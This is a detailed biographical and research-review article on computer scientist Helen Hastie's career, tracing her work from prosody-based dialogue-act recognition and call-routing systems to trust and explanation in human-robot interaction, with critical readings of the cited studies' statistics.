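# Helen Hastie: a career from spoken dialogue research to human-robot interaction at Edinburgh

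## Education and posts: what the records show

Helen Hastie is a computer scientist who studies how people talk to machines, especially robots. She is Professor of Human-Robot Interaction at the University of Edinburgh and, since August 2023, Head of its School of Informatics, which covers computer science and artificial intelligence. Her degrees are in linguistics and speech technology. She worked for about seven years in American industrial laboratories, returned to Scotland in 2008, and spent most of the next fifteen years at Heriot-Watt University, where her research moved from dialogue towards robots.

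A spoken dialogue system is a computer system that holds a conversation by speech. In the classic design, several programs work in a chain. Suppose a caller asks a timetable service for a train to Glasgow after nine. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words, and a second program picks out the details needed for the task, here the destination and the earliest departure time. A dialogue manager keeps track of the conversation and chooses the next move, such as asking where the caller is setting out from. Natural language generation, the automatic production of sentences from data or from a system's decisions, supplies the wording of that question, and a speech synthesiser produces the sound. The process repeats when the caller answers.

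An error in one program affects the programs that follow it. If the recogniser outputs "five" when the caller said "nine", every later program works from the wrong hour, and the system may show no sign of the mistake until the caller objects. Designers therefore have to decide when the system should check what the caller meant and how it should recover from a mistake. Such systems are also hard to evaluate, because callers can dislike a service even if its recogniser makes few errors, and can still find the right train using a clumsy one. Many newer systems replace several of the separate programs with one large neural network, but much of Hastie's dialogue research dates from the years when the programs were distinct and researchers could study them one at a time.

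Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots communicate, work together and judge each other. People standing beside a robot respond to its movements, voice and appearance as well as its words, but an operator on shore whose underwater vehicle is out of sight has to rely on the interface. Such a vehicle is an autonomous system, a machine that chooses its own actions for long stretches without direct human control. HRI researchers borrow a good deal from psychology. They have people interact with a robot or a simulation of one, change something about its behaviour, and measure what the people do and how far they trust it. In *Professor Helen Hastie appointed the new Head of School of Informatics* (2023), the University of Edinburgh described Hastie's interest as finding the best way to communicate with robots and autonomous systems so that people will adopt them.

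### Degrees and posts in order

| Date | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | University of Edinburgh | MA in Linguistics |
| 1996 | Georgetown University, Washington DC | MS in Computational Linguistics |
| 1997 | University of Edinburgh | Research associate and tutor, alongside doctoral study |
| 2000 | University of Edinburgh, Centre for Speech Technology Research | PhD |
| 2001 | AT&T Research Laboratories, New Jersey | Research associate |
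| 2002 | Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories, New Jersey | Lead engineering member; senior member from 2005 |
| January 2008 | University of Edinburgh, School of Informatics | Research fellow |
| 2009 | Heriot-Watt University | First post there; rank uncertain |
| October 2013 | Heriot-Watt University | Promotion; rank uncertain |
| July 2017 (date of notice) | Heriot-Watt University | Full professor |
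| August 2023 | University of Edinburgh | Professor of Human-Robot Interaction and Head of the School of Informatics |

At Edinburgh, as at the other ancient Scottish universities, the MA is normally the first degree in an arts subject, so no bachelor's degree is missing from the list. With her American master's a year later, she moved into computational linguistics, the study of language by computational methods. Her doctoral thesis combined the two subjects by examining how prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of speech) and the structure of a dialogue could help a computer recognise speech.

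The table lists Hastie as a research associate at Edinburgh in the late 1990s, which implies a salaried job. But in the acknowledgements of *Intonation and dialogue context as constraints for speech recognition*, a 1998 paper of which she was the fourth author, Taylor, King and colleagues note that she "holds an EPSRC studentship". This is a grant for doctoral students from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the British public body that funds research in those fields. Both descriptions could be accurate, since doctoral students often tutor and take on paid research alongside a grant. The acknowledgement is the firmer evidence because her co-authors wrote it at the time, and it indicates that she was mainly a PhD student in those years.

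### The American years

Hastie's publications, which she groups by theme in the University of Edinburgh's *Research Topics*, fit the dates of her two industrial posts well. Five of the papers there date from 2002, the year she left AT&T. Four of them are about evaluating spoken dialogue systems, and the fifth is about help for users of multimodal systems, which combine speech with other input such as a pen or a touchscreen. Two later papers suit an employee of a defence contractor. The first, from 2004 with Miksch and Daniels, is about establishing trust in a spoken language system for military use, and the second, from 2006 with three different co-authors, is about "augmented cognition".

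Two American patents belong with Hastie's work at AT&T, although the United States Patent Office granted them on 13 February 2007, about five years after she left. They cover context-sensitive help for multimodal dialogue, the same subject as the 2002 paper, and patents commonly take years to pass from application to grant.

The list includes only two papers from Hastie's more than five years at Lockheed Martin, compared with five from 2002 alone. This may be because work for military customers often stays unpublished. She also warns at the top of the page that she does not always keep it up to date, so the low count is weak evidence of how much work she was doing.

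The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, which Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh run together, has a profile titled *Prof. Helen Hastie* that gives her earlier employers as Heriot-Watt, Lockheed Martin and AT&T. It leaves out her return to Edinburgh on the 2008 fellowship. Her own University of Edinburgh homepage includes it, listing Informatics at Edinburgh, then Lockheed Martin, then AT&T, the reverse of the order in which she held the dated posts.

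### Her rank at Heriot-Watt

The one real contradiction in the record concerns the years from 2009 to 2017. In one chronology in circulation, Hastie joined Heriot-Watt in 2009 as an associate professor and was promoted to lecturer in October 2013, which reverses the order of the ranks. British academics traditionally start as lecturers, rise to senior lecturer or reader, and may then become professors. Many British universities now also use North American titles, calling a lecturer an "assistant professor" and anyone ranked between lecturer and full professor an "associate professor".

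Heriot-Watt followed this pattern. According to a notice in the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *News archive for July 2017* (2017), Verena Rieser, a colleague of Hastie's in the same school, joined the university in 2011 as "Assistant Professor/ Lecturer". The two titles evidently named a single rank, so a move from associate professor to lecturer would have been a demotion. A contributor's profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists the contributor as both a senior lecturer at Heriot-Watt and an associate professor in Hastie's school. This is weaker evidence, because the same person had been a senior lecturer at Glasgow Caledonian University and the older title may have stayed on the profile.

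The simplest correction is to swap the titles, so that Hastie arrived as a lecturer in 2009 and became an associate professor in 2013. A full professorship four years later would fit that sequence. But the swap requires both entries to be wrong, and it is possible that only the 2009 entry is. Hastie had been a research fellow at Edinburgh the year before, and she may have moved to Heriot-Watt in a similar research post. The lectureship in October 2013 would then have been a promotion, and the 2009 entry would show the title of associate professor, which she would have gained some time between 2013 and 2017. This mistake could easily come from a curriculum vitae that gives only the employer, the starting date and the current title.

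Her publications slightly support the research-post version. In 2008 she published a paper with Oliver Lemon and Xingkun Liu on software that builds dialogue systems automatically from a business's own materials. In 2009 the three published another paper on generating dialogue systems automatically, with a demonstration on the iPhone. The project continued through her change of employer, as one would expect if she had moved to carry on with the research rather than to take up a teaching job, though lecturers also keep their collaborators. Her Postgraduate Certificate in Academic Practice, a teaching qualification she took at Heriot-Watt in 2013, is consistent with either version. British universities often require it of new lecturers in their first few years, and a researcher about to become a lecturer might well take it too.

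The research-post version is perhaps more likely, since it assumes one error instead of two, but it is still a conjecture. It is safe to say that she joined Heriot-Watt in 2009 and was promoted there in October 2013.

Her full professorship is much better documented. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' announcement, *Helen Hastie Promoted to Professor*, is undated, but the Centre filed it in its archive for July 2017. It describes her as having "recently" become a professor, so the appointment may have come a few weeks earlier, but the year is well established. Any account that lists her as a lecturer after the middle of 2017 is out of date.

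According to the same notice, she was then on a Leverhulme fellowship. Her University of Edinburgh homepage and her Edinburgh Centre for Robotics profile both credit the award to the "Royal Society of Engineering/Leverhulme". The correct name is the Royal Academy of Engineering, which offers senior research fellowships with the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. This minor shared error and the close wording elsewhere suggest that the two biographies come from one text and don't independently confirm each other where they agree about her career.

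### Three forms of her name

Helen Hastie published her doctoral work as Helen Wright, so a search for "Helen Hastie" misses the beginning of her research career. As Wright, she was the sole author of a 1998 conference paper, *Automatic Utterance Type Detection Using Suprasegmental Features*, and the first author, with Poesio and Isard, of a 1999 paper, *Using High Level Dialogue Information for Dialogue Act Recognition Using Prosodic Features*. A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, instructing or acknowledging.

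The same team of three later wrote a longer article, *Automatically predicting dialogue structure using prosodic features*, under the names Hastie, Poesio and Isard. Its manuscript gives her name as Helen Wright Hastie, with an Edinburgh address. The shared co-authors, university and subject show that Wright and Hastie are the same researcher. Her own publication list names her as "Wright Hastie, H." on three papers from 2002 and as "Hastie, H." on two large collaborative papers from that year. From 2004 onwards she is always Hastie.

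The entry *Helen Hastie*, in a database of computer science authors, lists at least 101 papers from 2002 to 2024. It starts in the year the surname Hastie first appears on the papers in her list, and it omits the work she published as Helen Wright in 1998 and 1999. She was already publishing on prosody and dialogue as a student, but the entry makes it look as if she began at AT&T, two years after her doctorate.

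### Return to Edinburgh

On 4 May 2023 the University of Edinburgh announced that Hastie would succeed Jane Hillston as Head of the School of Informatics from 7 August. By then she was Professor of Computer Science and Human-Robot Interaction at Heriot-Watt. The notice of her promotion six years earlier placed her in the computer science department and described her research on trust and explainable AI for autonomous systems. It did not mention robots, though her publication list includes papers on robotic tutors from 2013 onwards.

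Hastie had worked with Edinburgh staff for years before she moved there from Heriot-Watt. At Heriot-Watt she directed the Centre for Doctoral Training in Robotics and Autonomous Systems, a PhD programme, and was academic co-lead of the National Robotarium, a centre for testing robots and bringing them into use. The two universities run both together. She had also previously been at Edinburgh as an undergraduate, a doctoral student and a research fellow.

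Her current biographies list the two Heriot-Watt roles as former positions. Her University of Edinburgh staff directory entry, *Prof Helen Hastie* (2024), gives her post as Head of School and her research areas as artificial intelligence, natural language and speech processing, and robotics and autonomous systems.

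## Speech and dialogue research: evidence from recorded and live conversations

### Prosody, dialogue acts and speech recognition

In the recordings that Hastie used for her PhD, people often said "okay" with a rising pitch when checking something and a falling pitch when acknowledging it. A speech recogniser that outputs only the word loses that difference, and her doctoral research was about how to use it. If a computer can use prosody and the conversation so far to identify a speaker's dialogue act, such as a question, instruction or acknowledgement, it can also recognise the words more accurately, because different acts tend to use different words.

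The recordings came from the Map Task, an exercise in which one person guides another along a route on a map. Taylor and colleagues used conversations between Canadian speakers, with each utterance labelled as one of 12 dialogue acts, such as "instruct", "acknowledge" or "yes-no query". Their system, which Hastie helped build as a student, combined several statistical models.

An intonation model estimated how well the pitch of an utterance fitted each label. It located the main pitch movements and described each by its starting pitch, size, duration and "tilt". Tilt measures the balance between rise and fall, from +1 for a pure rise to −1 for a pure fall. It is the average of two ratios, both calculated as (rise − fall) / (rise + fall), one using the sizes of the rise and fall and the other their durations. A dialogue model estimated how likely each label was, given the other speaker's last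 dialogue act and who was speaking. For instance, a question followed by a reply and an acknowledgement is more likely than three acknowledgements in a row.

The recogniser, for its part, processed every utterance 12 times. Each time it used a different language model, a set of probabilities for word sequences, trained on one kind of dialogue act. The model for yes-no queries favoured openings such as "is there", and the one for acknowledgements favoured "okay". The system then searched for the sequence of labels with the highest score over the whole conversation:

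score = a × D + Σ (b × S + c × I)

Here D is the log-probability of the sequence under the dialogue model. S and I are the log-likelihoods of each utterance from the recogniser and the intonation model, the sum runs over all the utterances, and a, b and c are weights tuned in advance. The researchers took the words of the final transcript from the language model that matched the chosen label. For example, if one person asks what sounds like a yes-no question and the other mumbles something short, the question makes a reply more likely, which favours "yeah" as the transcription.

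The combined system reduced the word error rate only slightly, from the ordinary recogniser's 24.8% to 23.7%. Even when the researchers supplied the correct dialogue act label for every utterance, the rate was 23.5%, so better prediction of dialogue acts could have gained almost nothing more. All the improvement came in utterances that open an exchange, such as instructions and questions. Recognition of replies and acknowledgements did not improve, but for these the dialogue act often matters more than the exact wording, and the system confused a "yes" reply with a "no" reply only once in the test.

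In their longer 2002 article in *Speech Communication*, Hastie, Poesio and Isard concentrated on predicting the dialogue acts themselves. They added the position of each utterance within a "game", meaning an opening move such as an instruction and the talk that follows until the speakers have settled it. Position helps to separate acts that sound alike. In their training data, an "okay" that acknowledged something never opened a game, while one that announced a new topic usually did.

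They trained the system on 3,726 utterances from 20 dialogues and tested it on 1,061 utterances from five dialogues with different speakers. Always guessing "acknowledge", the most common label, would have been right 24% of the time.

| Information used | Accuracy without position | Accuracy with position |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model only | 37% | 37% |
| Intonation only | 42% | 43% |
| Intonation and dialogue model | 47% | 50% |
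| Recogniser and language models | 40% | 45% |
| Recogniser, language models and dialogue model | 57% | 64% |
| All of these | 64% | 66% |

The rise from 64% to 66% was statistically significant, though most of it came from acknowledgements. The table shows less benefit from prosody than the overall result suggests. Adding intonation to everything else raised accuracy by seven points without position but only two with it, so intonation and position seem to provide much of the same information. The new position-based language models did not reduce word errors.

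Other researchers got similar results at the time. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, a study of 1,155 American telephone conversations, reported 65% accuracy from automatically recognised words and prosody, compared with 35% by chance and 84% for human labellers. Again, word errors fell only slightly. The two studies used different labels and speech, so their similar accuracy figures don't mean the systems were equally good.

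Recordings suit this kind of work because researchers can test every version of a system on the same speech. They also made the Edinburgh task easier than a live one, because human transcribers had already divided the speech into utterances and the system had each speaker's identity. But nobody in the recordings was talking to a computer, so the recordings could not show how people would respond to a computer's mistakes.

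### "How May I Help You?"

At AT&T, Hastie worked with conversations between people and machines. "How May I Help You?" was a call-routing system that greeted telephone customers with that question and let them answer in their own words. It then identified which of 14 services the caller wanted, such as a person-to-person call or credit for a wrong number, or passed the call to a human operator. After identifying a service, it asked for the details it needed, such as a card number. AT&T tried the system on real customers, while human agents monitored the calls and took over when they thought it was failing.

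Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2002), used 4,692 of these calls to train a program that predicted early in a call whether the call would go wrong. Hastie was the third of five authors. Walker, Langkilde and colleagues had already tried the idea without her in *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System* (2000). The Wright listed on that earlier paper is her AT&T colleague Jerry Wright.

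A call counted as problematic if the customer hung up, an agent took over, or the system carried out the wrong task. About a third of the calls were problematic, so a program that always predicted success would be right 67.1% of the time. The label was rough. Walker and colleagues point out that a caller might hang up because a child had started crying, and that some agents were quicker to step in than others.

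The predictor used information that the system logged automatically during the call, including the recognised words, the length of the speech, the system's confidence in each possible service, and the number of times it had repeated a question. The researchers knew from earlier tests that labels showing whether the system had understood each utterance would help a great deal. People had added these labels by hand, which is impossible during a live call, so the team trained a separate classifier to estimate them. The classifier was right for 90.1% of exchanges, against 43.1% for always guessing the most common class.

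They then trained the main predictor on these imperfect estimates instead of the human labels, so that it could learn to allow for the errors that would occur in use. For this method they cite Wright's earlier work on detecting speech acts from automatically identified intonation. That is the subject of Hastie's thesis, so she seems to have brought the method with her from Edinburgh.

The learning program, RIPPER, produced an ordered list of if-then rules from 3,825 calls, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 867. After one exchange (a turn by the system and a turn by the caller), accuracy was 69.6%, hardly better than always predicting success. After two exchanges, it was 79.2%, or 80.3% using only features that did not depend on AT&T's services. The higher figure is encouraging for using the method on other systems, although the researchers did not test it on one.

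One call that an agent took over can be traced through the published rules. The transcript is blank for the caller's first turn, and the system asked again. The caller said "I'm trying to call 1 8 hundred call A T T", but the recogniser's output included "can charge no one eight". The system logged 6.68 seconds of speech and a confidence of 0.81 that the caller wanted "dial for me", the service in which the system dials a number for the caller.

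One rule classes an utterance as misunderstood if it contains spoken digits and the system's highest confidence is at most 0.836. This utterance meets both conditions. A rule in the main predictor then marks a call as problematic if the system has misunderstood the second utterance, chosen "dial for me" and recorded at least 3.12 seconds of speech. All three conditions hold, so the rules would flag the call after two exchanges. In the actual trial, the system went on to ask whether the caller wanted to place a call, misrecognised a card number and asked for it again before the agent stepped in.

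After two exchanges, the predictor flagged 142 of the 285 problematic test calls and 34 of the 582 successful ones. It caught 64.4% of the calls in which the customer hung up but only 31.5% of those in which the system carried out the wrong task. Warnings probably mattered most in the wrong-task calls, since the system had no sign that anything was wrong. A new version trained on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls caught 78.6% of the wrong-task calls but also flagged 38.9% of the successful ones.

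The researchers tested the predictor on logs of real callers' conversations after the calls had ended. They left testing whether acting on a warning would keep a call from failing for later. Recorded calls can't show this, because if the system had asked a different question, the rest of the conversation would have been different too.

### Choosing which conversations to study

In *What's the Trouble* (2002), Hastie, Prasad and Walker applied a similar method to a different task, automatically finding conversations that went badly. A company with millions of calls could afford to transcribe only a few, and most calls went well, so its engineers could learn little from them. The researchers used 1,242 conversations between people and eight experimental travel-booking systems from Communicator, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. They set aside 248 for testing. The paper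 gives the number for training as 894, probably a misprint for 994.

They used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, with timing data and the dialogue acts of the system's own utterances as inputs. The trees classified callers by whether they had booked nothing, a flight only, or a flight with a hotel or car. Accuracy rose from a baseline of 59% to 85%. Much of this gain is less impressive than it looks, because a single test for whether the system had talked about hotels or car hire reached 79%, and such talk comes close to defining one of the three outcomes. For the simpler question of whether the caller had booked anything, accuracy rose from 86% to 92%.

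Satisfaction was harder to predict. The fully automatic version's predictions had a correlation of 0.484 with callers' survey scores, accounting for a little under a quarter of the variation. The method was still useful for choosing which conversations to transcribe. An engineer with time to transcribe 20 conversations out of 100 would find about 12 bad ones using the program, compared with about five by choosing at random.

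The paper also reports that the automatic version found 66.7% of the bad conversations, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the other three figures for that version imply about 44%. If 44% is right, the automatic version missed more than half of the bad conversations and did worse than the version that used human labels of task completion, which found 54.5%.

Hastie also worked at AT&T on how a system should help users who got stuck. *Context-Sensitive Help for Multimodal Dialogue* (Hastie, Johnston and Ehlen, 2002) describes a working help system for people who could speak or use a pen but often forgot the quicker commands. The first claim of the patented version, *System and method of handling problematic input during context-sensitive help* (RPX Insight), covers responding to repeated recognition failures by explaining aloud how to make a request without speech while showing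 a matching action on the screen. The patent listing *Helen Hastie* includes three AT&T patents, two granted in 2007 and one in November 2008, and none from her time at Lockheed Martin.

### A voice assistant on a ship

The best-documented Lockheed Martin system is SUSIE, the Shipboard Ubiquitous Speech Interface Environment. It ran aboard the *Sea Shadow*, an experimental US Navy ship for testing stealth and automation. Daniels and Hastie explain in *The Pragmatics of Taking a Spoken Language System Out of the Laboratory* (2003) that crew members could use the intercom anywhere on board to ask about the pressure, temperature or voltage of equipment elsewhere. They could also ask SUSIE to watch a sensor and call them back if the reading became abnormal.

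Discussions with the crew changed SUSIE's design. Users wanted the system to remember their last request between conversations, so that a sailor could log in and ask "What about now?" SUSIE had to find out what that sailor had been monitoring, get the current reading and report it. The crew left the intercom open throughout a conversation, which ruled out a button to mark when someone was speaking. The background noise also changed from room to room.

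The same paper describes a system that let US Marines order supplies by voice from a vehicle. The Marines wanted to spend little time on the radio but also wanted confirmation that the system had understood the order, so the developers held several sessions with them to find replies that were short but still gave that confirmation. Radio distortion made recognition too difficult, so the team put most of the system on laptops in the vehicle. Loud noises caused less trouble than the team had expected because people usually stopped talking until the noise had passed, though some users insisted on shouting at the system.

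A recorded corpus would not have revealed most of these problems. But Daniels and Hastie give no accuracy figures for either system, so it is unclear how often SUSIE answered correctly. Four years later Lockheed Martin (2007) listed the *Sea Shadow* among the "successful applications" of its speech technology, but the company was describing its own product. Hastie's share of the work is also unclear, because the 2003 paper covers five years of development at the laboratory and she had joined only the year before.

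### PARLANCE and the timing of speech

After returning to Scotland, Hastie compared test conditions more directly in a 2011 paper with 13 co-authors, listed in the computer science database entry *Helen Hastie*. The paper compares live and control results from the Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010. In a controlled test, researchers can give callers a task and check whether the system completed it. Live callers behave more realistically because they have their own reasons for ringing, but it is harder to know what would have counted as success.

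From about 2012 to 2014, Hastie worked on PARLANCE, a system that let people search by voice for things such as restaurants. Her team demonstrated it in 2013 and presented a mobile version in English and Mandarin in 2014. PARLANCE was an "incremental" dialogue system, which starts processing speech while the user is still talking and can begin its answer before it has planned all of it, whereas a conventional system waits for the user to finish, processes the whole utterance and then produces a whole reply. The incremental approach shortens silences, but the system has to keep selecting how much to say and when.

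When a user asks for a cheap Italian restaurant and the search finds six, reading out all six with their addresses gives the user too much to remember, but naming only one may lead to another round of questions. Waiting for the complete search results causes an awkward pause, but if the system starts early, it may have to fill time or correct itself.

In a 2012 paper, Dethlefs, Hastie, Rieser and Lemon approached these decisions through information density, a measure of how much information speech carries at each point. In information theory, a word with probability p in its context carries −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of one half carries one bit and one with a probability of one sixteenth carries four. In the reply "I found a cheap Italian restaurant called Rosa's", the user could have predicted most of the words before the name. An interruption during those words does little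 harm, but one that covers the name may make the reply useless. The same four researchers published a companion paper that year on reducing the need for fillers, the words a system uses to hold its turn while it works out what comes next.

Hastie also returned to her doctoral subject in this work. In 2013 she, Cuayáhuitl, Dethlefs and Lemon published papers on recognising dialogue acts when the speech recogniser produces several possible transcriptions and when users interrupt the system. In 2026 Hastie described how end-to-end models, which learn to produce a reply directly from a user's input, have since replaced the design built from separate components.

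## Robots and trust: evidence from experiments with people

### From tutors to underwater vehicles

Hastie's research on robots began in education. In 2013, as part of the EMOTE project, she and colleagues in several countries published a paper on "empathic" tutors, software or robots that detect a pupil's mood and adjust the teaching to it. The database entry *Helen Hastie* lists about 16 papers on such tutors from 2013 to 2017. One version used a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and several taught map reading or ran a treasure hunt. An early demonstration showed a "Wizard of Oz" interface, which lets a hidden person control a robot that appears to act by itself. The last paper, from 2017, was on how a tutor's voice and appearance work together, a subject close to her earlier research on speech.

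Hastie's work on underwater vehicles began in 2015 with a prototype, built with Zhuoran Wang, that turned data from a vehicle's mission into a debrief for its operators. The project was similar to work she had been doing since 2013 with Dimitra Gkatzia and Oliver Lemon, generating written feedback for students from time-series data (measurements taken in sequence). A vehicle's log is also time-series data. By 2016 the system could also produce reports during the mission.

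One of her vehicle papers from 2017, when she held her Royal Academy of Engineering/Leverhulme fellowship, has the word "trust" in its title. The fellowship and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, funded the research in *MIRIAM* (2018), a short paper by Hastie and four colleagues about a chat interface for these vehicles. *MIRIAM* lists explaining the reasons for a vehicle's actions as future work.

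Three larger projects supported the research that followed. The ORCA Hub, which EPSRC funded from 2017 to 2021, developed robots to inspect and service offshore oil platforms and wind farms, as Hastie and colleagues describe in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (2019). HUME is a partnership between Heriot-Watt and the Edinburgh company SeeByte on human-machine teamwork at sea. The £3 million Node in Trust, part of a national programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, paid for much of the work on a robot that serves coffee.

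### Explaining what an underwater vehicle is doing

An operator on shore knows little about what a submerged vehicle is doing, because sound signals carry much less data through water than radio does through air. The vehicle may also change its plan when a current shifts or its sensors detect something new. SeeByte's commercial software, SeeTrack, shows the mission on a map and in a table. MIRIAM adds a chat window where an operator can type questions, such as when the vehicle will be ready for retrieval, and get answers. It also sends unprompted warnings, for example when the battery falls below 50%. Like the older dialogue systems, it is built from separate components, all of which follow fixed rules because the funders wanted predictable language.

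Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, tested whether the chat window improved operators' situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The 16 participants were SeeByte employees who had all worked on the original software. Each watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the map on one side and the chat on the other. The experimenter paused it to ask eight questions, such as whether the battery would last until the recovery point, and then asked where each answer had come from.

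Participants used the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, with an answer counted in both totals if they used both. Those who relied more on the chat also answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams. The engineers used the chat more often than a display they had built themselves, even though the chat was new to them and they had only just read a tutorial on it.

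Robb and colleagues conclude that chat can improve situation awareness compared with graphics alone. But everyone in the study had both, so there was no graphics-only group. The engineers who were better at following missions may simply have been quicker to adopt the chat. Participants also seem to have been allowed to consult the interface while answering. If so, the study partly measured how easily they could look things up. With an average score of 85.2%, the 16 participants gave only about 19 wrong answers in total, which is very little data for a correlation. They rated the combined system well for usability, at about 76 out of 100, but their satisfaction with the chat itself averaged only 3 out of 5.

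The researchers explained that they had chosen an observational design because experts on these vehicles are scarce. A month later, the same group wrote less cautiously in a second paper that MIRIAM "has been shown to increase situation awareness".

That second paper, *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), describes a controlled experiment on how MIRIAM should explain a vehicle's behaviour. To build the explanations, the researchers had an expert watch videos of missions and say aloud why the vehicle was probably acting as it was, then turned the comments into a tree of possible reasons. If an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, for instance, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission so far. It may reply that the vehicle is either getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, with medium confidence in each. When more data arrive, it can give one reason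 with high confidence.

This method doesn't require access to the vehicle's program, so it should work even for a vehicle controlled by a neural network. But the explanation is an expert's reconstruction, and it could sound convincing while being wrong about what the program did.

The experiment varied the number of reasons in an explanation and the amount of detail in each reason. The 21 participants were all specialists in software for underwater vehicles. Each watched three videos with the same style of explanation, and seven people saw each style. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had helped them understand.

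| Explanation style | How the vehicle works (1–7) | What it was doing (1–7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 76.7% |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68.4% |
| All likely reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72.0% |

Brief explanations that gave all the likely reasons did best on both questions about understanding. The researchers report that these differences were statistically significant but that the differences in trust were not. Explanations that gave a single reason may have done badly because, in one of the videos, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second questions, which made MIRIAM appear to change its mind. Participants who had seen all the reasons from the start had less cause for surprise.

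The paper reports a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 17.8 for the two understanding scores combined. This test ranks all the scores and compares the groups' ranks. With three groups of seven people, a value that high would require almost no overlap between the groups, but the scores overlapped heavily. The researchers probably counted each person's ratings of the three videos as separate data, which makes the result seem more certain than it is.

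The participants also judged their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the vehicle would do next. Before they began, they had rated their knowledge of such vehicles at more than 6 out of 7, so they may have preferred short explanations because they already knew the details that a beginner might need.

For *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), Robb, Liu and Hastie recruited members of the public online to watch videos of robots failing to complete an inspection. Under some conditions, explanations that included the history of the mission raised trust and confidence and helped people keep an accurate idea of what had happened. A failed mission is a better test of explanation than a successful one, since an operator whose robot has failed needs to know how far to rely on it next time. Raising trust is not always the right aim after a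 failure, and the researchers wrote of managing "the appropriate amount of trust".

### Robots at a public exhibition

In 2019 the ORCA Hub team took its robots to the Royal Society's Summer Science Exhibition in London. The exhibition had 12,653 visitors in a week. Visitors steered small toy robots around models of an offshore platform and a wind turbine, because safety rules excluded full-size machines. In *Robots in the Danger Zone*, Robb, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) used a short quiz to test whether the exhibit changed what people knew or thought. They collected 426 responses from people aged about seven and up. Of the 423 who gave an age, 188 had already seen the exhibit and 235 had not.

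Each person looked at a picture of one of four inspection jobs and chose a robot and a sensor for it. Visitors who had seen the exhibit scored 0.63 out of 1 on the choice of robot, against 0.53 for the others, and the two groups scored almost the same on the choice of sensor. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that this was partly because the quiz asked about things that many visitors had not come across at the exhibit. The right answers weren't obvious either. For one job, four of the seven experts who set the marking scheme chose a flying robot and three chose a legged one.

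The paper's results don't support its best-known finding, that the exhibit changed younger people's opinions about the future of dangerous work but not older people's. The effect appeared for only one of the four jobs, and the results and discussion sections give opposite directions for it. The results section also reports a large change among people over 54, from an average of 1.33 without the exhibit to 3.20 with it, on a scale of 1 to 5. Those averages and their standard deviations are consistent with groups of nine and five people. It is also unclear whether the ratings were about humans or robots doing the job, since the paper describes them both ways.

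A similar problem affects the finding that people aged 16 to 34 thought the jobs more dangerous than the next age group did. On the printed scale, 1 meant very dangerous and 5 completely safe, so the younger group's higher average of 2.77, against 2.40, means they thought the jobs safer. The researchers may have reversed the scale before their analysis, but they don't mention doing so. That leaves the modest conclusion that a few minutes with the robots had little measurable effect on visitors' knowledge or opinions. The visitors did enjoy themselves, judging by the comments the Royal Society collected.

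### The robot barista

Experts on underwater vehicles are hard to recruit for experiments, so the Heriot-Watt group chose a task almost anyone can do, ordering a coffee. They built the Robo-Barista, a talking robot head connected to a coffee machine. The head is a Furhat, which has an animated face. The group had already used a Furhat in 2019, when Lopes, Robb and colleagues had one speak for robots working elsewhere (*Towards a Conversational Agent for Remote Robot-Human Teaming*).

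In its first large barista study, which it presented in 2022, the group gave the robot two personalities, one extrovert and one introvert. The extrovert's voice was 20% higher, 20% faster and 6 decibels louder than the standard setting, and the introvert's was lower, slower and quieter by the same amounts (Lim, Lopes and colleagues, 2023, *We are all Individuals*). Hastie had studied these elements of prosody in human speech for her doctorate. The extrovert also said things like "How about I make you a Ristretto?", while the introvert's wording was more tentative.

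The 202 participants, recruited online, watched a video of each version serving a customer for about 90 seconds. Of these, 130 preferred the extrovert and 125 trusted it more. However, participants had to pick one, and 8.4% explained that they trusted both equally. The average scores on the seven-point trust scale were much closer, at 4.98 and 4.79. Introverted participants liked the extrovert robot as much as extroverted ones did, which counts against the theory that people prefer robots with personalities like their own.

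People's existing attitudes to robots were more closely related to their trust than the robot's personality was. Those with more negative attitudes gave lower trust scores to both versions, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.58. The experiment gives good evidence that changing the voice and wording together affects first impressions, because every participant saw both versions and the order varied. But it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. Both versions also served the coffee successfully, and no participant had to make themselves heard by either.

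In *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) studied the robot, now called Alex, in conditions closer to ordinary use. They put it in a common room for staff and postgraduates at Heriot-Watt for six weeks. Users brought a mug, showed a loyalty card and could have one free drink a day. Alex remembered their usual order and made small talk. If they agreed, it also checked their faces for signs of tiredness and might suggest an extra shot, and one user wrote afterwards, "Do i constantly look tired?"

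Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 completed the surveys at both the start and the end. Those who trusted the robot more at the end also found it more useful (a correlation of 0.77) and liked it more (0.54). The researchers summarize this as trust affecting these perceptions, but a robot could equally earn trust by reliably making good coffee, and elsewhere in the paper they allow for both possibilities. They had also planned a survey after every third drink to follow changes in opinion, but only eight people filled one in. The survey at the start didn't measure trust in this particular robot, so the study can't show whether trust rose or fell over the six weeks.

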